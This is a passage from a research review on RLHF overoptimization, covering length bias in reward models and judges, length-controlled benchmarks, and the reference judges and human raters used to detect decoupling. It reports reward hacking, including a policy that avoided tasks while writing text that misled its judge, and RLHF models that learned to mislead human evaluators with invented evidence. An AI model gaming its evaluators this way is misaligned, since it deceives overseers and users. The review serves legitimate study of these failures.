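Once the excellent answer was the shorter one, the lawyers preferred it less than half the time. To estimate the contribution of length, the study assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer by some amount L and that being shorter hurts it by the same amount. With Q standing for everything else that favors the excellent answer,

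0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, which makes Q = 0.070. Under this assumption, length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 percentage points by which the excellent answers originally beat chance, or about 66 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 94 percent.

The study explicitly does not present this as an estimate of length bias. Longer answers may contain more useful analysis, so part of L may be real quality. Rewriting an answer to a target length may also change its quality in other ways. An intermediate answer that grows from 800 words to 2,400 may raise issues it had left out. The lawyers would then have good reason to prefer it, and the 66 percent would overstate their bias. If the model instead added padding, the new answer was probably worse and the lawyers preferred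 it anyway, so the 66 percent would understate their bias.

Counting the relevant points in each version would help decide between these readings, and the rubric scores for the original answers provide a partial count. When answers from different quality levels were compared on a single criterion, they earned the same score about three-quarters of the time, even though their lengths differed substantially. The extra words may often have added nothing that the experts who wrote the rubrics wanted, or the rubrics may have omitted what made the better answers better.

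The results with GPT-5.4 as the grader suggest another possibility, that longer answers may cover more of what the task requires but also include more that they shouldn't. Higher-quality answers earned more points for what they included, but the rubrics' deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material offset those gains.

### Padding and truncation

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a comparison of nine ways to reduce judges' biases, includes a cleaner test that adds words without adding facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version of each, averaging 178 words, that added elaboration but no new facts. For a second test, Soumik cut each of 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of its length, so that the longer version was more complete.

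For the first test, the table gives the share of each judge's choices that went to the longer answer minus the share that went to the shorter, so zero means no preference. The last column gives the share of complete answers that each judge preferred to their shortened versions.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, simple prompt | Preference for the longer answer, prompt with reasoning and rubric | Complete answer preferred, simple prompt |
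|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With a simple prompt, three of the five judges preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, by a margin of six pairs out of 50. These results correct the study's original analysis, which found that all five judges preferred concise answers but had confused an answer's position in the prompt with its length. The test is also imperfect, because in 16 pairs the answer that was meant to be expanded came out shorter than the original.

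All five judges did well on the truncation test, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on it. The test is therefore informative mainly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the complete answers without favoring longer answers in general. Their results show that a judge can reward completeness without rewarding padding. Soumik ran these models between April and June 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

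Four of the five judges shifted toward the longer answers when the prompt asked them to reason step by step and score five criteria, including completeness. The same four also agreed more often with human choices on a separate set of 400 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 58 to 70 percent, while GPT-4o's rose by less than one percentage point. Better agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist padding, perhaps because people's own choices also favor longer answers.

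The judges in the study showed a stronger preference for formatting than for length. When the same content appeared both as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time, while two human readers chose it 57 percent of the time. This suggests that judges value formatting more than readers do, although two readers are too few to measure the difference precisely.

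### Whether readers can spot the errors

The value of an answer also depends on whether the reader can tell when it is wrong. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 working professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an analysis and conclusion from GPT-5. Eight of the conclusions were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the preceding reasoning intact. Participants judged whether each answer was right.

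| GPT-5's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 72% | 81% | 80% |

The table shows the estimated share of participants who judged the answer correctly. They caught the most errors in medium-length answers. A very short answer may offer too little reasoning to check against the conclusion, while a long one may take more effort to check or seem more convincing. If professional raters also miss errors in long answers, a reward model trained on their choices will fail to penalize those errors.

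The evidence for a best length is weak, however. The 95 percent confidence interval for medium-length wrong answers runs from 36 to 71 percent and overlaps the intervals for short and long ones. With seven wrong answers across three length groups, each group averages just over two questions, so differences between the questions could explain the result. The longest answers had only 150 words, so the study provides little evidence about answers of several hundred words. Its clearest finding is that participants accepted many wrong answers at every length.

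### Added content and added words

To separate content from length, Hou and colleagues used a larger dataset, SciArena, in which 102 researchers made 12,249 choices between research answers. For each pair, they estimated how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. They then estimated how this unique content and length each affected the choices, holding the other constant.

The researchers were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of additional unique content. Length had no clear effect on their choices. On the same answers, two of the language-model judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, strongly favored length as well as unique content. Skywork, a model trained to judge answers, showed almost no preference for length.

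The ResearchQA annotators showed the reverse pattern, strongly preferring longer answers but showing no detectable preference for unique content. Hou and colleagues suggest that this may be due to differences in the annotators, the answers and how the choices were collected. The measure of unique content automatically compares the meaning of two texts, so it counts even a false or irrelevant statement if the other answer lacks it.

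Whether a longer answer is better depends on the task. A survey of a research field or a review of a contract has many points to cover, and a longer answer can cover more of them. On math problems with one correct result, wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and a model may lose little by writing less. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), training a model to prefer shorter answers cut answer length by 30 to 60 percent without a significant loss of accuracy. But much of the text in such answers is the model's working, so this result doesn't directly apply to explanations written for a reader.

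Whether a longer answer is better also depends on the reader. A patient may need an explanation that a specialist would skip. Readers' beliefs about the writer also matter. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers generally preferred a wordy legal document to a brief one. But they preferred the brief one when it was labeled as written by a human and the wordy one as written by AI. They took length as a sign of eloquence in a human writer and of uncertainty in an AI.

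The same hundred added words can therefore be useful for one question or reader and padding for another. When training uses many kinds of prompts, length may stop helping on simple questions while it still helps on broad ones. If the judge favors length equally on both, training will keep lengthening the answers to both.

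## How much of the measured gain from RLHF is length

A model usually scores higher and writes longer answers after RLHF than before. Several research groups have estimated how much of the higher score comes from the added length. Their estimates range from about a third to nearly all of it, partly because the groups measured different gains.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The best-known estimate comes from Singhal and colleagues, who in 2023 trained Meta's Llama-7B with PPO on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people chose the better of two answers to general questions. In Stack, users' upvotes determined the better answer to technical questions from Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each conversation, using prompts designed to make one more helpful than the other.

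The researchers grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained model's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the *non-length reward gain*. It estimates how much the reward rose among answers of about the same length.

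| Dataset | Mean length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain within buckets | Share within buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. On Stack, a much larger share came from higher scores among answers of similar length, but the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

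A made-up example with two length buckets shows how the method works. Before training, 80 percent of answers are short and get a reward of 0, and 20 percent are long and get 1. After training, 20 percent are short and get 0.05, and 80 percent are long and get 1.05.

average before = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

average after = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.85

The average reward rises by 0.65, but the reward within each length bucket rises by only 0.05, so about 8 percent of the gain (0.05/0.65) is not due to length. The other 0.60 comes from the 60 percent of answers that moved from the short bucket to the long one, where rewards are 1 point higher.

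More generally, let p be the share of answers in a bucket and r their average reward. If both models supply the same number of answers, the total gain is exactly

Σ p̄ · Δr + Σ r̄ · Δp

where Δ is the change during training and a bar marks the average of the values before and after. The first sum is the gain within buckets, and the second is the gain from moving between them.

This calculation divides up the gain but doesn't identify its causes. Suppose the policy in the example had learned to add a needed warning to its short answers, which made them long. Suppose also that the reward model gave them the extra point for the warning. The numbers would be the same, so the method would still attribute 92 percent of the gain to length. The buckets also mix answers to different prompts. The starting model's long answers may be to questions that needed them, while the trained model's may be to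 simple questions.

On WebGPT and Stack, training lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets contained many from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers closer to their original length. The share of the gain that occurred within buckets became 15 percent on WebGPT, 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack. The earlier figure of 2 percent for WebGPT is thus sensitive to the penalty, but length still accounts for most of the gain on two of the three datasets. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.20 with the strong penalty and 0.82 with the ordinary one, but the gain within buckets was nearly the same (0.03 and 0.02), so the additional optimization raised the reward almost entirely by lengthening the answers.

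The reward models help explain why answers grew longer. On WebGPT, the reward model amplified a slight preference for length in its training data. The longer answer was preferred in only 56 percent of training pairs, but the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 among eight answers to the same question. PPO alone doesn't seem to have caused the growth, because answers did not get longer when the researchers trained a policy against a harmlessness reward model that tended to score longer answers lower.

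### Rewarding length alone

The bucket method divides up the training score. To see what length does to win rates, Singhal and colleagues removed the reward model and used a formula instead:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer gets a reward of 1 at the target length and 0.5 at half that length, regardless of its content.

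AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with mean lengths in tokens in parentheses.

| Source of the answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
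| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about two points, so the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

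The last row is evidence that the simulated annotators do not simply prefer long answers. For that row, the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length, yet they won only about half of their comparisons. Training on length must therefore have changed something about the answers besides their length.

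Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive or rambling text is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that is penalized for moving away from that model may have to reach the target length with more descriptive writing. The run without the penalty fits this explanation, since its answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer and won less often. On Stack, all four methods gave about the same result, so length alone may have been enough.

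The experiment is therefore better evidence about the reward models than about the value of length. The reward models were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, yet they improved the policy no more than using a token count as the reward did. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the reward model wrote almost twice as many tokens as the one trained on length and had about the same win rate.

These results come from small, old models whose answers were at most 256 tokens long. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated annotators may also have a length bias. Further checks were consistent with these results. DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets, a reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the original, and attempts to curb length usually lowered the reward.

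### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Another approach uses regression to estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) for models that summarize Reddit posts. People compared the models' summaries with summaries by the posts' authors. RLHF had made the models' summaries longer, in a task that asked for fewer than 48 tokens.

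The researchers fitted a logistic regression to people's choices. For summaries from two sources, A and B, it has the form

log-odds of choosing A = a_A − a_B + b · log(length of A / length of B)

Each *a* measures how strong a source is apart from length, and *b* measures how much length helps. When the two lengths are set equal, the last term is zero and the remaining terms give the length-controlled preference. With length controlled, people preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the authors' own about 65 percent of the time, a drop of about 5 percentage points. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only on example summaries.

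One third is much less than Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, and the judges here were people. But the tight length limit also left the policy little room to write more, so the result may not carry over to open-ended answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a similar correction to a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions. Each model competes against a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The regression has three terms:

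log-odds of a win = model + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction

The model term measures general strength, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term uses a tanh function, which flattens out, so the first hundred extra tokens count for more than the tenth hundred. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*. Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The log-odds are 0.8, which gives a win rate of 69 percent. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55 percent.

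Correcting for length makes the benchmark harder to game. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 23 to 64 percent, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 42 to 52 percent. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

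Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking after the correction for length. One, based on Mistral, had a raw win rate of 34.9 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for a version of GPT-4 whose answers were less than half as long. After the correction, the two were nearly equal, at 30.0 and 30.2 percent. If the correction is right, the whole 19-point lead was due to length.

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a correction for length and formatting. Its usual scores come from a Bradley–Terry model of people's votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. They divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they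 have 500 and 520. Length had a much larger effect than any formatting feature. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended style control beyond length and formatting to include emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the style control used by a competing leaderboard.

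### How length controls can remove quality

These regressions attribute to length any advantage that grows with the difference in length. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that the model's effect on the judge's choice through length should not count. But a response can be longer because it contains more useful content, and the regressions can then attribute the benefit of that content to length.

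Controlling for length can remove a gain that came entirely from content. In a hypothetical example, a judge counts correct facts and ignores length, and each fact takes 30 tokens. The trained model gives between zero and four more facts than the baseline, depending on the question. It wins half the time when it adds none and the answers are equally long, and nearly always when it adds four. A regression can attribute this entire advantage to the length term, which leaves a length-controlled win rate of 50 percent even though the judge had no length bias.

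Real data lie somewhere between this case and pure padding, and the regression alone can't show where. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. In the summarization study, RLHF improved coverage of the post's main ideas more than accuracy or coherence, so some of the 5 points that the correction removed may have been real quality.

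The value of length can also differ between writers. In a separate test on news articles, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that 100 more characters would raise a summary's rating on a seven-point scale by 0.87 points for their larger RLHF model and 0.14 points for the reference summaries. The model's summaries averaged 175 characters and the reference summaries 314. Their regression for Reddit posts and the one for Chatbot Arena each assume that length is worth the same for every writer, which overcorrects for some and undercorrects for others.

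Length-controlled AlpacaEval avoids this problem by estimating φ separately for each model, but a developer could then cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9 percent. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent, so the truncation still worked to some extent.

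Corrections inside the training reward can fail as well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method that estimates how a reward model's scores depend on length and subtracts the estimated effect. Across a set of chat answers, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 over five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them this new correlation was stronger than the original one. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a correction that nearly removes the correlation across prompts could still push the policy toward answers that are too short.

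In another experiment, they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the loss. The penalized model also expressed more confidence, and the researchers think the pressure to gain reward had shifted from length to confident wording, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the missing words contained the right answers.

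### Getting the same gain without the length

Newer reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares several methods designed to prevent this and reports a correlation of 0.47 between length and score even for the best of them. Some of that correlation may exist because longer answers are actually better. A more direct test is whether training can produce the same gain while answers stay short.

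Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models against a recent reward model. In one run per model they used ordinary GRPO. In the other, they multiplied each answer's reward by

1 / (1 + 0.33 · length / average length in the group)

An answer of average length keeps about 75 percent of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60 percent. The longer answer therefore needs a reward about 25 percent higher before the reduction to match the shorter one after it. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, with mean lengths in tokens in parentheses.

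| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| with GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| with GRPO and the length factor | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| with GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| with GRPO and the length factor | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

With ordinary GRPO, the 8B model gained 13 points on Arena-Hard and doubled the length of its answers. With the length factor, it gained 16 points and its answers stayed the same length. A large gain on this benchmark therefore doesn't require longer answers. But the gain from ordinary GRPO may still have come from length, since two policies can reach similar scores in different ways.

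The 4B model's result depended heavily on the evaluation. After ordinary GRPO, its score rose by 19 points on Arena-Hard and fell by 6 on AlpacaEval, though its answers more than doubled in length on both.

### Training on a rubric without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training. The method uses two copies of the starting model. One copy, the policy, receives only the prompt and writes an answer. The other stays fixed and receives both the prompt and the rubric. At each token of the policy's answer, the fixed copy calculates probabilities for the next token, and the update moves the policy's probabilities toward them. The policy gradually learns to write as the starting model would if given the rubric. The method does not score answers, so the policy has no score to raise by writing more.

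The researchers compared this method with GRPO on medical and science questions, using four Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini judged answers during GRPO training, and the stronger GPT-5.4 graded the answers from both methods. On average, the method without a judge raised scores by 6.1 percentage points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the methods were about equally good.

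On the two Qwen-2.5 models, GRPO's answers were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as those of the method without a judge at the best checkpoints, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long at the end of training. On the larger of these models, the method without a judge reached its best score with answers about half as long as GRPO's. The two Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer, did not follow this pattern. On science questions, GRPO shortened their output relative to before training, while the other method lengthened it somewhat.

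Rezaei and colleagues also had a language model check the medical claims made by the larger Qwen-2.5 model:

| Policy | Claims per answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After training without a judge | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |

If the shares apply to all claims pooled together, a typical GRPO answer had about 21 correct claims and 17 false ones, while a typical answer from the other method had about 17 correct and 9 false. GRPO's longer answers added about four correct claims and eight false ones. These counts are approximate because the checker was a language model, but such a large difference suggests that much of the added length was harmful to a patient.

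But GRPO's longer answers did better on some tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions outside the training data, the same GRPO policy scored 32.9 percent, while the policy trained without a judge scored 30.1 percent. The two policies differed in more than answer length, so neither result isolates the effect of length.

A stronger training judge also changed the comparison. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, GRPO's best score on science questions was 39.2 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for the method without a judge. At the end of training, GRPO's answers were about 1,200 tokens long and the other method's were about 900. In medicine, the best scores were practically equal (36.7 and 36.8 percent), although GRPO's final answers were again longer, at about 1,200 tokens compared with 700. The extra length may have helped on the science questions, but it came with no higher score on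 the medical ones.

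## What stands in for true quality

To detect decoupling, researchers need a second score that tracks quality more closely than the training judge's score does. The source of that second score, which may be another model or a group of people, is called the *reference*.

A reference is most useful when its errors differ from the training judge's. Each score is a sum of three parts:

training score = quality + shared error + training judge's own error

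reference score = quality + shared error + reference's own error

Suppose that between two checkpoints quality falls by 2 points, the error shared by both judges grows by 3, and the training judge's own error grows by 4. If the reference judge's own error stays the same, the training score rises by 5 points and the reference score by 1. The gap between the scores widens by 4 points, which is the growth in the training judge's own error. The shared error cancels out of the gap, but it makes the reference score rise while quality falls. Comparing the two scores would therefore not detect a preference for length that both judges have.

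| Reference | How it differs from the training judge | What the two may share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to the other half of the data | It learned from different comparisons | The labelers, the kind of model, the kind of answers |
| Gold judge | It is larger, and its scores define the truth | Whatever the training judge learned from it |
| Panel from other developers | Other companies trained its members | The rubric, and habits common to language models |
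| Judge without the rubric | It has no list of criteria to check | Habits common to language models |
| Human raters | They are people | Any bias the training judge learned from human choices |

### A reward model fitted to separate data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) adapts the usual division of data into a training set and a test set. Researchers at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. The researchers split these comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then used PPO to train policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored them throughout training with the other.

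The two reward models agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

This reference needs no new ratings, but each reward model learns from only half the data. According to the researchers' fit to their helpfulness data, that lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point.

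Its main weakness is that the same pool of crowdworkers labeled both halves of the data, and the same language models wrote the answers. Bai and colleagues warned that the two reward models might have "correlated robustness failures", and one of their examples suggests what such a failure could look like. One answer to a question about how US presidential elections work said only that the model didn't know, while another gave a detailed explanation with wrong figures. The reward models strongly preferred the detailed one. If neither half of the data trains a reward model to avoid this mistake, both reward models will make it.

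These runs also provide little evidence about length, because the researchers limited answers to 32 tokens.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. They suggest this is because good answers are harder to tell apart and the data contained few of them. Their final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74 percent of pairs from early models, but on 67 percent of pairs from policies already trained with RLHF. A second reward model used as the reference is likely to have the same difficulty, and so to become less reliable as the policy improves.

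### A gold judge that defines the truth

Synthetic experiments use a gold judge in place of the missing true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as the gold judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu, Yue Yu and colleagues (March 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

The gold judge scored answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others, the *reasoning judges*, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do partly by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the checkpoints on 1,000 separate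 prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score from their own judge, but their gold scores fell as training continued. Using a larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The gold score, which the experiment treats as true quality, kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. By that measure, the policies were excellent.

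However, a reading of 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge showed that the policy consistently avoided the task and wrote text that misled the judge about the quality of its answer. Several rewrites of the gold judge's prompt did not stop this.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with a baseline model's. It scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, more than Gemini 2.5 (85.2) or o4-mini (79.8), and 39.1 percent on hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show that a judge from another developer would make the same mistake.

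Training a judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning seems to have affected whether policies earned high gold scores. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, policies exploited those judges without earning high gold scores. This may be because a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its flaws, so the same text gets undeserved high scores from both. The study did not test this explanation directly.

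A gold judge can score 164,000 answers without anyone reading them, so it is far cheaper than human labeling. It also lets researchers compare training judges under identical conditions. But its scores represent true quality only because researchers define them that way, and this experiment produced policies that scored well while failing to help the user.

### Judges from other developers

When no model defines true quality, researchers often use a strong judge from a different developer to stand in for it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15.

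If one grading uses 3,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, it costs about 0.1 cents with the cheaper model and 2.4 cents with the stronger one. Grading 1,000 answers every 20 steps for 600 steps would cost about $720 with the stronger model. Using that model to reward 2,048 answers at every step would cost about $29,000. The token counts and the 2,048 answers per step are assumptions.

Researchers can check a held-out judge against people before relying on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 60,896 physician labels from HealthBench. The judge did better than the average physician on three of seven themes and fell furthest behind on complex responses. However, it was not fully independent, because the same model had proposed the grading dimensions for the paper's new training method.

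A panel can reduce dependence on any one model. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which triples the number of calls. The panel's unanimous verdicts matched medical experts' pass/fail labels about as well as the individual models' verdicts did. The panel scored 80.5 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, while its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

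Shared errors may explain this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number of judges is n if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 1 if they all make identical errors (ρ = 1).

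The study tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known labels. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models didn't help much either. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

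Older models show the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on classifying how one sentence relates to another, with 100 human labels per item. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even its unanimous verdicts were right only 91 percent of the time. On this task and two similar ones, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel, though identifying that judge requires human labels.

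For detecting decoupling, how much the panel's errors correlate with the training judge's matters more than how much they correlate within the panel. Three judges that share all their errors can still expose a training judge that makes different ones. In tests, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges. A frontier judge may therefore be a good check on a small training judge, at least for ordinary answers. But the Llama policy described above is a warning that training can find the unusual answers on which two judges fail together.

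### A judge without the rubric

A panel that applies the training rubric misses whatever the rubric leaves out, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare answers without the rubric. The models scored each answer from 1 to 7 for completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, then gave an overall score.

In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it did not. The panel's majority votes with and without the rubric agreed on only 28 percent of prompts.

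The same models made both sets of judgments, so the difference must come from their instructions. This reference is independent of the rubric but not of the models' biases. No one has to write criteria for it, but each comparison takes six calls because each of the three models judges the answers in both orders.

Even without a rubric, a judge's prompt can still favor some kinds of answers. The prompt instructed the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions and the separate score for conciseness may have increased the preference for the starting model's shorter answers. The reversal might have been smaller with a different prompt, especially since the judges that Ansari and colleagues tested on medical questions strongly favored longer answers. Repeating the comparison with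 several prompts would show how much the result depends on the wording.

### Human raters

Human judgment is the obvious reference for the quality of answers written to help people. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare checkpoints from their RLHF runs, a test they called "slow and expensive". The crowdworkers' ratings improved during training, but by less than the reward model predicted.

Much of that gap arose because the two tests used different conversations. The crowdworkers rated conversations in which the models under test had written every reply, but the reward model's prediction was based on single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written. When the researchers applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came much closer to the ratings. A gap between a judge and human raters is therefore clear evidence of overoptimization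 only if both evaluate the same answers.

RLHF can also make human raters less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a model arguing for one of them. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

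The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to human judgments on that task and one to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of reward | Human error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
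|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up making more errors than they would have by guessing between the two answers.

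The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch because their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. When the researchers instead rewarded a policy for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning in general.

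The time limits probably made the task harder, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The study did not test whether more time or expertise would have prevented the drop in evaluators' accuracy. It also compared the models only before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show when during training that drop began.

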